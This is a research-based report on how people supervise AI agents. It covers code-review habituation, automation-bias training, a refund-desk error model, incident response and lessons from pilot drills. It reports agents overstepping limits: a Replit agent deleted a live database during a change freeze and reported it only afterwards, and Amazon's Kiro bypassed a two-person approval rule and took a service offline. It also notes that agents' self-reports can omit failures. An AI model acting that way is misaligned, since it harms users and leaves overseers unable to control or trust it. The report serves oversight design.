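*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests from AI agents in public software projects during the first seven months of 2025, 11,429 reviews in all. Approvals rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between the first and last tenth of people's reviews, the number of comments per review fell by 22% and the number of words in them by 28%. The typical time between an agent submitting its code and a person reviewing it grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. Of the reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so and the rest stayed the same.

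Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code was good, approved code to clear a growing backlog, or become habituated and inspected less because earlier approvals had gone well. The researchers favour habituation combined with a growing workload. Their main evidence is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that reviewers with justified trust would have kept inspecting as thoroughly as before.

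More approvals and fewer comments are weaker evidence of careless review than they seem. Reviewers mostly comment when they find something to criticise, so better code would produce the same pattern even if they read every line. Inspecting less is also reasonable when trust in the agent is justified. The study has no measure of code quality, as its authors acknowledge, and the makers of all four main agents updated them during the study period.

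A better argument against the view that reviewers' growing trust was justified is that approvals rose with each reviewer's own experience and hardly at all with the calendar date. If updates to the agents had caused the rise, approvals should have increased with the date. But experienced reviewers may also have learned which jobs to give an agent, in which case the code they saw did improve with their experience.

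Workload probably explains part of the change. The longer delay fits a backlog, though it measures time in the queue, not time spent reading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a wider decline in review comments in public AI research projects. By mid-2026, human comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 level for pull requests with signs of AI use, and to 46% for those without. If reviewers were only getting used to agents, their comments on human code should have fallen less, though some of the code without signs of AI use was probably written with AI too. But Yu and colleagues found that approvals of human code in the same projects fell while approvals of agents' code rose. Overload would presumably have made reviewers more lenient with both.

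Habituation is plausible mainly because of Anthropic's experiment, in which people refused fewer dangerous commands and the quality of the agent's work could not explain the decline. It is unknown how much of the code reviewers' change is due to habituation. Yu and colleagues show that people became more lenient towards agents as they gained experience, but not that the leniency was a mistake.

Two other findings are evidence against a general collapse of review. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), the share of agents' pull requests that got no review fell from over 50% in 2025 to about 12% in February 2026, close to the rate for human ones. This doesn't measure how carefully people reviewed the rest. In the company with the output mandate, the number of changes that developers later had to undo grew 1.4 times while pull requests grew 1.8 times, so the share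 undone fell. Evidence like this could justify less checking, but it counts only the faults that somebody found.

### Which failures training could reach

Some of these failures come from not knowing what to look for. The aquarium visitors might have caught the invented price if they had learned to ask which figures the agent had found and which it had assumed. The programmers who ran general checks needed to know how to test for a particular fault, and those who misread the evidence needed practice in reading it. Developers who trust a plan can learn that agents depart from plans. A course can teach all of this, most directly by exposing trainees to real failures. Trust in an agent's work on an unfamiliar subject is harder to correct, because the supervisor has to learn the subject or pass the case to somebody who knows it.

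Training can help an operator with a heavy workload choose which cases to check closely, but only the company can give her enough time to check them.

Monitoring also fails when the screen leaves out information the supervisor needs. Even a well-practised supervisor can't tell what a set-up script will do if the request shows only its name. Zhong and colleagues want the file system to record what each command changed and to hold the changes until the user has reviewed them. In *ParallelPilot* (2026), 16 developers tried a control screen for running several coding agents at once. They found the work easier to coordinate and felt comfortable supervising more sessions, but the screen did not make the agents' work easier to verify. A company that responds by giving each person more agents could end up with less checking than before.

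Training can only partly help with drifting attention and habit. Trainees can learn to notice the signs, but about 86% of the testers in Anthropic's study approved the dangerous command, which took no special knowledge to recognise. Fewer, more informative approval requests would probably help more than a lecture on staying alert.

When an operator misses an error, the company can find out which kind of failure it was by giving her the case again, with plenty of time, and telling her that it contains an error. If she still cannot find it, she needs training or a better record of what the agent did. If she finds it in two minutes, she knew what to look for, and the company should check how many cases she had that day.

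## Training operators to catch an agent's errors

Training in which operators experience a system's failures themselves makes errors less likely but doesn't rule them out, and it seems to help mainly with the kinds of failure they have practised. Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of the experiments, which tied complacency to competing tasks, also concluded that neither training nor instruction can prevent automation bias. That conclusion holds up well for instruction, meaning a warning that the system can fail, but it is too pessimistic about training with real exposure to failures. Some of the best evidence for such training comes from Manzey's own laboratory in Berlin.

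### A warning compared with a failure

The Berlin experiments use a simulated spacecraft with an automatic life-support system. When something breaks, an automated aid raises an alarm, names the fault and suggests a repair. The operator can check the aid by clicking on tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading stays visible for ten seconds, so the log of clicks shows what the operator looked at. The operator also has two small side tasks, which take attention away from checking.

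Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, trained 24 engineering students on this simulation and excluded one who ignored the instructions. The students first learned to find and repair faults by hand. The experimenters then warned all of them that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten practice faults, and the experimenters told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected the faults. The other students practised with an aid that made no mistakes.

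In the 100-minute test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then raised no alarm for the tenth. Of the students who had only heard the warning, 80% missed that fault, compared with 18% of those who had met silent faults in training. The gap is large, but each group had only about ten people, so it amounts to roughly eight people against two. The students who had met silent faults also looked at more readings while everything seemed normal, about 19 a minute compared with 14.

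The last fault in the test came with an alarm and a wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Those who had seen faults that raised no alarm in training did no better than the rest. Before accepting earlier diagnoses, both groups had checked only about 60% of the readings needed to confirm them.

An earlier Berlin experiment, also with 24 participants, found the opposite pattern. In that experiment, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. The trainees later checked diagnoses more thoroughly than people who had only heard a warning, but they didn't look at the readings any more often when there was no alarm.

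### Why the lesson is so narrow

The students who encountered silent faults correctly learned that the alarm was unreliable, but they had seen no evidence that the diagnoses were unreliable too. Bahner and colleagues regard this as a good sign, because people who can tell a system's reliable parts from its unreliable ones can trust each part as much as it deserves. The drawback is that a trainer has to demonstrate every kind of failure separately.

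The two checks are also different activities, so practice in one is not practice in the other. Finding a silent fault means looking around when nothing seems to be wrong, while catching a wrong diagnosis means looking up particular readings after an alarm and before ordering the repair, when the suggested answer is already on the screen. Students who made one kind of error were no more likely to make the other.

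The refund agent's "uncertain" mark works like the alarm, and its verdict works like the diagnosis. If the company trains operators only on wrong refusals that the agent failed to mark, they will probably open more unmarked cases but still confirm a wrong verdict on a marked one. The agent also does much more than the aid did, such as reading attachments, looking up rules and writing to customers. It is unknown whether an operator who has seen it misread a receipt becomes more careful about its reading of dates. Distrust might spread more easily between functions when users see the agent as a single thing. Bahner and colleagues mention an older study in which distrust did spread from one function to another, but a company would be unwise to count on that.

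### What a real failure does to later checking

Most of the students who had practised with a faultless aid missed the first silent fault in the test, but only 22% missed the next one, about the same as the students who had met such faults in training. Although one real failure taught them as much as the training would have, training is still worth having because the first failure then happens in practice, where it harms nobody, rather than at the refund desk, where it costs a customer money.

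How long the lesson lasts matters more in a job that goes on for years. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, tested 88 engineering students on the same simulation. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. The aid then diagnosed either five or 20 faults correctly before giving all the students a wrong diagnosis. Only 4.5% of the students who had seen the early failure followed the later wrong advice, compared with 20.4% of the others. This is the clearest evidence that experience can reduce commission errors.

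The early failure lowered the students' trust at once, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to restore it. But they continued to open 97.4% of the readings they needed, compared with 92.0% among students who had seen no failure. An operator may therefore say she trusts the agent again while still checking it properly, so a trust questionnaire is a poor measure of how well the training has lasted.

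The percentages rest on only 11 mistakes, nine by students without the early failure and two by students with it. Almost all of the difference comes from the short runs. After five correct diagnoses, six of 22 students without the experience followed the wrong advice, and none of the 22 with it did. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students without it and two with it followed the wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues found no significant effect of the length of the run, but the numbers are too small to show whether the lesson wears off. An operator who reviews 60 refunds a day will usually see 20 correct decisions before lunch. The researchers also warn that a laboratory compresses into hours what takes months or years at work.

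### Looking without seeing

Telling operators to open the evidence will not prevent every commission error. Of the 11 students who followed the wrong advice, six had skipped some of the readings they needed, but the other five had opened all of them. *Misuse of automation*, an earlier account of the same experiment by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, reports that the researchers stopped the simulation when the students followed the advice and asked them what they had seen. Four of the five could not answer correctly. Three remembered a normal nitrogen flow, as the aid's diagnosis implied, although the flow on the screen had been much lower.

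The pattern was stronger in another experiment by Manzey and colleagues. Of the 18 students who followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 had opened everything they needed to check it. Students who noticed the mistake spent much longer on the readings that did not fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it went through the readings at their usual speed.

A company that logs whether operators open each attachment would count those 11 students as careful. It would learn more by asking operators to note briefly what each attachment shows. The note takes perhaps 20 seconds, and an operator who has only glanced at a receipt will have trouble writing down its date and amount.

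### Twenty hours of AI literacy

General courses about AI usually explain failures without having trainees practise catching them. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial from 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed 20 hours of AI-literacy training, which covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. Each then had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

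Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss fell on the three cases with flawed advice, it averaged about 28 points per case. The physicians did not have to use the advice and could consult ordinary reference sources.

The trial shows that automation bias can persist after a 20-hour course, but not how much the course helped, because every physician had taken it. Untrained physicians might have lost 30 points, or the same 14. The registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?* (2025), gives the aim as measuring the extent and patterns of the bias, so the lack of an untrained group is a flaw only if someone uses the trial to judge training. Some of the loss may also reflect missing good advice on three cases rather than being misled, since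 the comparison group had sound advice on all six and nobody worked without AI. A later trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026), again gave AI-trained physicians six cases and tested a prompt meant to make them more careful.

Knowing the job well offers some protection against accepting an agent's errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from about 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial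 Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) reports a simulation with 20 radiology residents, in which those further on in their training had about a tenth the odds of automation bias. That study was small and used written case descriptions instead of images. For the refund desk, this evidence favours former claims clerks as operators, although even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of their ratings wrong when the suggestion was wrong.

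### Learning from feedback when to believe an AI

People can quickly learn to judge when an AI is likely to be right if they are told the answer each time. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, along with an AI's opinion about which colour had the most dots and its confidence. The participants judged whether the AI was right, then immediately learned the answer. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the only useful information was the confidence score. After 50 rounds, which took most people less than ten minutes, accuracy had risen from 62% to 86%. The share of the AI's wrong answers that people accepted fell from 48% to 18%, while the share of correct answers they accepted rose from 72% to 90%.

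Participants learned equally well whether the AI was consistently too confident or not confident enough. But many failed when the researchers reversed the scores so that high confidence meant a likely error. In that version, 44% of participants were still performing poorly in the last 20 rounds, compared with less than 15% in the others. People seem to find it easier to adjust for overstated or understated confidence than to accept that a score means the opposite of what it appears to.

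The dots experiment made learning unusually easy because the confidence scores separated right from wrong answers almost perfectly. Real models can be much less informative, as GPT-5-mini was in the study by Xu and colleagues, and practice can't teach people to use a signal that carries no information. Before training operators to use the refund agent's "uncertain" mark, the company should count how often marked and unmarked decisions were wrong in a sample of finished cases.

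Without feedback, people may learn nothing about an AI's reliability. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had people answer questions about science, logic and probability, then discuss five of them with an AI that argued for an answer. The AI was always right for some participants and always wrong for others. When the researchers revealed the correct answer after each conversation, people followed the reliable AI 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. When they didn't, the reliable AI persuaded people 38% of the time and the unreliable one 48%.

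The questions were hard for the participants, who did no better than chance on them beforehand. Refund clerks would probably do better, because they know more about refunds and can sometimes tell that a decision is wrong without being told. But they get little feedback at work, since a customer whose claim they wrongly refuse may never complain, and one they wrongly pay won't. A practice session can show them the correct answers, which they rarely learn on the job.

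Jones and colleagues also found that a conversation with the AI persuaded people much more than a bare statement of its answer. Arguing for the truth made the AI little more persuasive, except with people who were already very confident in their own answer. An operator who is unsure about a refusal and asks the agent to justify it may therefore become more convinced even if the refusal is wrong. It's safer for the operator to look at the evidence before asking.

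Practice with too many errors can also teach people to avoid a useful system. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, gave 577 people a diagram-drawing AI that failed 10%, 30% or 50% of the time, and people who saw more errors used it less. That is sensible if errors are as frequent at work as in practice, but if practice exaggerates them, trainees may distrust the real agent more than they should.

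Good habits from training may also weaken once people are free to choose. Patton, Clegg and colleagues (2025), in *(Some) Benefits in Operator Decisions to Use AI After Experiencing Optimal Outcomes*, had people judge ships' movements with help from a machine-learning aid. The researchers first required them to gather a lot of evidence and use the aid. When people could decide for themselves, they gathered less evidence and used the aid less, but they still did better than in trials without it.

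### Using the agent as a teacher

The refund operators already know how to decide a claim, but the people who replace them may not. An AI can help teach them the task, but this doesn't seem to teach them to catch its mistakes. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this at a Chinese teaching hospital, where 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from scans. After a one-hour lecture, they attended a 25-minute workshop on ten real cases. For some novices, an AI system outlined the suspicious spot in each scan, listed its features and estimated the probability of cancer. All the novices then judged 30 new scans, with or without AI help.

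Among novices who judged the new scans without help, those who had seen the AI's notes in the workshop were right 71.0% of the time, compared with 67.8% for those who had not. Those who had AI help in both the workshop and the test did best, at 81.3%.

The AI was wrong on five of the 30 scans. Novices who had trained with it rejected its wrong verdicts 65.5% of the time, and novices who used it only in the test rejected them 66.7% of the time, so the training brought no improvement. Training did make novices better at accepting its correct verdicts. He and colleagues report a gain in rejecting wrong verdicts when they count the AI as predicting cancer only if it gives a probability of at least 95%. That definition makes the AI wrong on 13 scans instead of five, apparently because a tumour it rates as 80% likely to be cancer now counts as missed. Someone who agreed with the 80% rating would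 then appear to be correcting the AI.

Training with the AI made second opinions within a team less useful, because people who learn from the same teacher tend to make the same mistakes. He and colleagues calculated how well groups of three novices would do by majority vote. Groups that trained with the AI but worked without it fell 6.4 points short of what they would have achieved if their mistakes had been independent, compared with 5.1 points for groups that never had AI help.

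In a further experiment, novices judged 15 scans with AI help and then 15 without it, and the best performers won a prize. They scored 87.7% on the unaided scans, compared with 77.8% for novices who had worked alone throughout, and their mistakes were less alike. This suggests letting new operators compare their own judgement with the agent's during real work, at least where they can always see the evidence, as the novices could. Trainees have much less to learn from when an agent gives only a verdict.

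### What an operator's flag is worth

Good training reduces unnecessary interventions as well as missed errors. The refund team reviews 480 decisions a day, of which about ten are wrong and 470 are right. If its operators catch 60% of the wrong decisions and mistakenly flag 5% of the right ones, they flag six wrong decisions and about 24 right ones, so only about one flag in five is justified. Right decisions are 47 times as common as wrong ones, so even a small error rate on them produces many false flags.

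| Wrong decisions caught | Right decisions flagged by mistake | Justified flags per day | False flags per day | Share of flags that are justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 5% | 6 | 23.5 | 20% |
| 90% | 5% | 9 | 23.5 | 28% |
| 60% | 1% | 6 | 4.7 | 56% |
| 90% | 1% | 9 | 4.7 | 66% |
| 80% | 15% | 8 | 70.5 | 10% |

Better detection saves three more customers a day from a wrong decision, but barely raises the share of flags that are justified. Cutting false flags from 5% to 1% raises that share to more than half, although the operators still miss four errors a day. The operators in the last row have merely become more suspicious. They catch more errors than the original team, but only one in ten of their flags is justified.

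False flags matter most if a flag reverses the agent's decision. The original team would miss four wrong decisions and reverse 23.5 right ones, so the 480 cases would contain 27.5 errors instead of ten. If both kinds of error are equally bad, operators who catch 60% of wrong decisions improve on the agent only if they flag fewer than about 1.3% of the right ones.

A company can avoid this by having a second operator decide each flagged case from scratch. Reviewing 29.5 flags a day at eight minutes each takes about four hours. If the second operator is as accurate as the first and judges independently, she will uphold 3.6 of the six justified flags and about 1.2 of the false ones. That leaves roughly 7.6 errors instead of ten. The gain will be smaller if both operators tend to misjudge the same cases, which may happen if they trained on the same examples.

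### A practice session, step by step

*Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025), a review of 35 studies, found that explanations from an AI often fail to improve people's decisions, and that getting people to verify for themselves is more promising. The session below applies the experimental findings to the refund desk. A medical school has piloted a similar format for students, with a lecture on the limits of AI followed by diagnosis with a chatbot (*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, 2026). Nobody has tested the session below as a whole, and its numbers are starting points.

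1. The trainer collects real decisions by the agent, including its known mistakes. Two experienced clerks decide each case separately without seeing the agent's verdict, and the trainer uses only the cases on which they agree. Otherwise the trainee may get feedback that is itself wrong.

2. The trainer picks 24 cases, of which eight contain an error. There are two examples of each of four kinds: a wrong decision that the agent did not mark as uncertain; a marked case with a wrong recommendation; an amount or a rule that the agent assumed without looking it up; and a summary that reports a check the agent never made. The Berlin results are the reason for covering every kind. Several of the 16 sound decisions should look odd, such as a large but legitimate payment, so that trainees also learn when to leave a decision alone.

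3. The trainee hears that the share of errors is much higher than at work, but not which cases contain them. She opens the evidence for each case, writes down her own decision and notes in a few words what the decisive document shows. Only then does she see the agent's verdict, which she accepts or flags with a reason.

4. She gets the answer at once, while she still remembers the case. After a miss, the trainer uses the log and her note to find out what went wrong. If she did not open the document, they discuss which documents to open. If she opened it but noted something it does not say, she reads it again, slowly. If she read it correctly and drew the wrong conclusion, she needs to learn more about refunds. The trainer explains a false flag just as carefully, by showing her what made the decision right.

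5. After the 24 cases, which take a little over three hours without the feedback, the trainer gives her two results for the day: how many of the eight errors she caught, sorted by kind, and how many of the 16 sound decisions she flagged. She then practises further examples of any kind that she missed twice.

6. On another day she reviews an ordinary batch of 60 cases with one or two errors in it. The agent's verdict is visible from the start and she decides for herself what to open, as in the real job. She gets the answers at the end of the day. This step is there because the habits that a trainer imposes may fade when trainees are free to choose, and because eight errors in 24 cases give a false picture of the work. An operator who catches 60% of errors and flags 5% of sound decisions would be right in 86% of her flags on the practice cases, and in about 20% of them at the desk.

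7. The company repeats the session with new cases when an update changes the agent or when somebody discovers a new kind of error.

An operator who catches 60% of errors will miss a single error four times in ten, so the ordinary batch does not work as a test. The 24 practice cases give a rough score, and further sessions or errors planted in live work can make it more reliable.

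## Handling exceptions

When an operator flags a claim that the agent wrongly refused, someone still has to pay the customer and correct the agent if it is making the same mistake on other claims. How hard this is depends a good deal on who finds the mistake and when.

### Who finds the exception

Agents report some exceptions themselves, as the expense agent did when it stopped to ask about the hotel cap and Meta's Muse did when it passed a phone call to a person. The operator then knows something is wrong, but she arrives in the middle of a case and sees it as the agent describes it. The report may also come too late. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, analysed 695 publicly documented incidents. In one, from July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a company founder's live database and only then reported it.

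Operators notice other exceptions while monitoring. Nobody has described the problem to them, so they have to work out what it is, when it began and how many cases it affects.

The remaining exceptions are discovered only after they harm somebody, if at all. On the refund desk, a team that catches 60% of the errors it sees notices about six of the day's 20 wrong decisions, and the other 14 reach customers. A customer wrongly refused a refund may complain, but one wrongly paid has no reason to. The staff who answer complaints therefore need to know that a single complaint can be the first sign of a fault affecting many customers, and whom to tell.

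An agent can harm people who have never dealt with it. Wang and colleagues describe an incident in which Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was supposed to fix a bug and instead took a cloud service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. The people who lost the service couldn't stop the agent. Collections of public incidents can't show how common each kind of incident is, because they leave out exceptions that nobody notices.

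### From stopping the agent to recording the case

Suppose the shop extends its usual 30-day return period to 60 days for December purchases, starting on a Saturday in January. The agent keeps applying the 30-day limit. At 11 on Monday morning, an operator notices two refusals that quote the old limit.

She stops the agent before looking for the cause, because it decides another 125 claims every hour. A complete stop adds about 65 claims an hour to the backlog, because eight operators can decide only about 60 an hour by hand. If the software lets her block only refusals based on the deadline, the other work can continue. If she doesn't know how far the fault extends, it's safer to stop everything and narrow the stop later.

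A stop has to cover whatever the agent has already set in motion. Pausing the agent won't hold back 40 refusal emails already waiting in the mail system. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security threats to AI agents, recommends revoking the agent's credentials, blocking its outgoing traffic and freezing its queues. Telling the agent to stop isn't enough either. The Replit agent deleted the database during what it later described as a freeze on changes. Kiro had inherited an engineer's extended access and bypassed a rule that two people must approve changes to live systems. In both cases a rule forbade the action, but the agent still had the technical means to do it.

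Next the operator checks the payment, mail and warehouse systems to find out what the agent has done, because an agent's own account may leave out its failures, as Mitchell and colleagues warn. Somebody saves the logs before anyone restarts the agent. The operator also searches back to the first wrong decision instead of starting from the ones she noticed. In this example, the agent has made about 2,250 decisions since Saturday morning, and the search finds 70 refusals of December purchases that quote the 30-day limit.

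How much a supervisor can undo depends on the action. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends sorting an agent's possible actions before it goes into use, according to whether people can reverse them, pause them, compensate for them or do none of these.

| What the agent did | Can she undo it? | What she does | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marked the claim as refused | Yes | Reopens the claim | Nothing, if nobody has acted on the record |
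| Told the warehouse to return the goods to the customer | Only until the van leaves | Holds the parcels | Parcels already on the road |
| Emailed a refusal to the customer | No, but the shop can make up for it | Sends a correction and pays the refund | A customer who no longer trusts the shop |
| Reported the customer to a fraud database that other shops use | No | Asks the database to correct the entry | Refusals by shops that have already read it |

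*When Agents Act Unwatched* argues that people should judge an undo by its consequences. For example, restoring a file on one computer doesn't withdraw a software release that already contains the changed version. Similarly, the refund software could show all 70 claims as reopened while the 70 customers still believed they had lost their money. The paper also recommends more evidence and independent review before an action that nobody can repair. On this desk, a person would have to approve every report to the fraud database.

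The operator now has to settle the 70 claims and decide whether the agent may carry on. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (2026) separates responses that continue the work, such as trying again or returning to an earlier state, from halting and escalating. Continuing is permissible only if both the state the agent returns to and its next action are acceptable. The operator could restore the 70 claims to Friday's state, which is sound, but the agent would refuse them again because it still has the old policy. *AIR* (2026), a system that automates incident response for agents, makes the agent abandon its original task once the repair is complete. The operators can likewise take the agent off the 70 claims and decide them themselves, which takes each of the eight operators about 70 minutes.

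She escalates whatever she lacks the authority or knowledge to settle. The person who maintains the policy file has to correct it, and the fraud reports probably need a lawyer. Her message should include what she knows, what she has already done, which decision she needs and by when. She should also state in it what will happen to the customers in the meantime, or escalating will only move the case to another queue.

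Finally, she records the case, with a timeline and the reasons for each decision. *SoK* recommends turning every incident into a test for the agent, and *AIR* derives a rule from each incident to check the agent's later plans for the same mistake. *When Agents Act Unwatched* says every action needs an identifier, so that a customer can challenge a refusal without access to the company's software. The trainer can also use the record as a real case for practice.

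This order of work comes from computer security, where it is standard. Separate evidence, mostly from pilots, addresses whether people can carry out a practised response when something goes wrong without warning.

### Emergencies that arrive unannounced

Pilots rehearse emergencies regularly. In *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), Casner, Geven and Williams tested 18 working Boeing 747 pilots in a realistic simulator. All 18 responded correctly to every emergency that matched their training. When the same emergencies came in unfamiliar ways, the pilots frequently struggled or made critical errors.

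Geven's explanation is that ordinary drills leave out recognising the emergency, since everyone knows what is coming and when. Operator training can have the same gap. If the trainer announces at the start that the agent is using an out-of-date policy, the operator practises responding to the problem but not noticing it.

Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017) compared how well airline pilots recovered from stalls they expected and stalls that surprised them. A stall is a loss of lift that occurs when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle. Again, surprise made recovery harder.

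A simulator experiment at Delft University of Technology tested a remedy. Twenty airline pilots spent about half an hour practising how to handle engine and rudder failures in an unfamiliar type of aircraft. Ten knew which failure was coming and repeated it several times before moving on to the next. The other ten knew only that something would go wrong, and the experimenters varied the order of the failures, their timing, the side of the aircraft affected and the wind. This second group took longer to identify the failures during practice.

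All 20 pilots then flew from a different airport. One engine gradually lost power, and later the rudder lost most of its effect, so they had to find a way to land that they had not practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air.

The gap is very large for such a short session, but there were only ten pilots in each group and the test came straight after the practice, so nobody knows how long the benefit lasts. Varied practice gave no measurable advantage in another surprise, a false speed reading, which was unrelated to the failures they had practised. The pilots seem to have learned how an aircraft behaves when its engines pull unevenly, which they could apply in a new situation, but they did not become better at handling surprises in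 general. Varied drills on out-of-date policies should therefore help a refund operator deal with an out-of-date price list, but they probably won't help with an agent that invents a customer's consent.

### Calming down before deciding

Some airlines and researchers also train pilots to manage their own startle and surprise. Startle is a fast stress response to something sudden or threatening, while surprise is discovering that events don't match one's expectations. Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues (2020), in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, taught 12 airline pilots a four-step procedure: calm down, observe the instruments, outline what the problem might be, then lead with a plan. Another 12 practised the same scenarios without it.

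In four tests with startling failures, the pilots who had learned the procedure made better decisions than the other pilots, meeting 60% of the researchers' criteria on average compared with 34%. But they were worse at the immediate job of keeping the aircraft under control, meeting 55% of those criteria compared with 78%. In one test, where cargo slid backwards and forced the nose up, at least five of the 12 pilots started calling out their instruments before they had brought the nose down, although the researchers had told them that flying the aircraft came first. An operator could make the same mistake by working through a checklist of questions about the agent's behaviour while the agent goes on refusing claims.

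Another difficulty is getting people to use the technique at work. *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a report by the Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR) for Europe's aviation regulator, describes a similar technique, which the centre and the airline KLM taught to about 40 pilots. The pilots got better at collecting information after an unexpected event, but did not improve on most other measures of performance. They liked the training, and 64% said they would use the technique in future. About two months later, 18 of the pilots answered a follow-up questionnaire. Nine had been startled or surprised since the training, but only one had used the technique to control the reaction. Seven had used it on other occasions and said it calmed them.

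NLR suggests that one short session was too little, and that colleagues who had not taken the course made the technique harder to use. Only 18 people answered, but the result is a warning about transfer, the use of training at work. Participants' enthusiasm at the end of the course was a poor guide to what they did later.

### Training that teaches the wrong response

Training can also make people worse at their work. In 2009, a Colgan Air aircraft stalled near Buffalo, and the captain pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it. According to Aviation Week's *The Crosscheck*, this was consistent with his simulator training, in which the goal was to keep the aircraft level. In 2001, an American Airlines pilot responded to turbulence from another aircraft with such violent rudder movements that the tail failed and the aircraft crashed. US investigators listed the rudder's design and the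 airline's training as contributing factors. They found that an unrealistic simulator exercise might have taught pilots to associate such turbulence with aggressive control.

Pennings, Landman and Groen (2025), in *Factors Related to Negative Transfer of Training in Safety-Critical Professions*, discuss the American Airlines crash and call this effect negative transfer. They say it is most likely when the practice situation looks like the real one but works differently. They found little experimental evidence for it outside the laboratory, so they interviewed ten training experts, mostly from aviation. The experts worried about rushed sessions and about instructors who don't understand the limits of their simulators. All agreed that their organisations seldom measure how training affects performance.

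Some instructors fear that flying past alarms in training teaches pilots to ignore them. Two Dutch experiments looked for this effect and found little of it. In one, reported in *Does deliberately going beyond alarms in stall recovery exercises lead to negative training?* (Landman, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 20 pilots practised by flying into a stall themselves, past successive alarms, before recovering. Another 20 took over a simulated stall already under way and had to respond at once. In a later surprise test, the first group reacted no more slowly than the second. They also seemed somewhat better at recognising a stall, though that difference could be due to chance.

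The other experiment, *Negative Transfer of Training* (2023) by the Dutch research organisation TNO, studied the effect of instructors overruling a trainee's correct response to an alarm to save time. Instructors did this with 19 pilots during training, while another 19 met no such alarms. The two groups performed about equally well in the later test. TNO still regards the results as a sign of negative transfer, because 32% of the pilots said they had been confused and that the training had influenced their decisions. These self-reports are weak evidence, but a single session with experienced pilots is also a weak test of habits that form over years.

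### Rules for agent-failure drills

The refund company could draw several rules from the pilots' experience.

- Tell operators that drills will happen, but not when or what will go wrong. Include some in which nothing is wrong, such as a run of legitimate refusals after a change in the rules. *SoK* recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through an invented incident. These are a cheap way to practise escalation, but everybody knows in advance that there is an emergency, just as the 747 pilots did in their usual drills.

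- Vary how a fault appears. An out-of-date policy can show up as a run of refusals, an angry letter or a question from the agent. Pennings and colleagues cite an experiment in which both too little and too much variation led to negative transfer, so beginners should meet several versions of one fault before the trainer mixes different faults.

- Let some failures develop from the first wrong decision, and begin others with a sudden hand-over. Landman and colleagues recommend this mixture for stalls.

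- Have operators practise stopping the agent until they can do it without thinking. Only then teach them the questions to ask afterwards.

- Give the practice system the same controls as the real one. If pausing the agent also holds back its emails in the drill but not at work, operators will learn to forget the mail queue.

- Do not score people on how fast they restart the agent or clear the backlog. Pilots who learned to keep the aircraft level were pursuing a sensible goal at the wrong moment, and an operator who has learned to keep the queue moving may do the same.

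- If the instructor has to cut a correct response short, say afterwards that it was correct.

- Repeat the drills, and train everybody who would have to respond together.

Nobody has tested these rules on people who supervise AI agents, and the comparison with flying has limits. A company can usually pause an agent, which a pilot can't do with an aircraft in mid-air, so operators have more time to think if they pause the agent first. They are also less likely to be startled. Chen (2026) found in a pilot study that stronger startle was associated with slower information processing, while surprise was not. An operator who finds two odd refusals on her screen is surprised rather than startled. She probably needs the breathing exercise less than the habit of gathering facts before settling on an explanation.

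Pilots usually get an alarm, whereas many agent errors come with no warning. Aircraft change slowly, so a drill on engine failure stays useful for decades. But an update can remove an agent's old faults and introduce new ones within a day, so trainers have to keep collecting new cases. The pilots in these experiments were also professionals who knew the basics thoroughly, and most had thousands of hours in the air.

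The refund company has one advantage over an airline: it can run a copy of the real agent on copies of real claims at little cost, whereas a flight simulator only imitates an aircraft.

### The argument that supervising erodes the supervisor

Drills keep staff practised in emergency response, but drills alone do not maintain their skill at deciding refunds. Skill loss is the decline in a person's ability to do a task that a machine now does. Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" (1983) argues that automation leaves people with the tasks that are too hard to automate, takes away the practice those tasks require, and makes people monitor a machine, which they do badly. Mitchell and colleagues summarize this argument as "oversight degrades the overseer" and apply it to AI agents.

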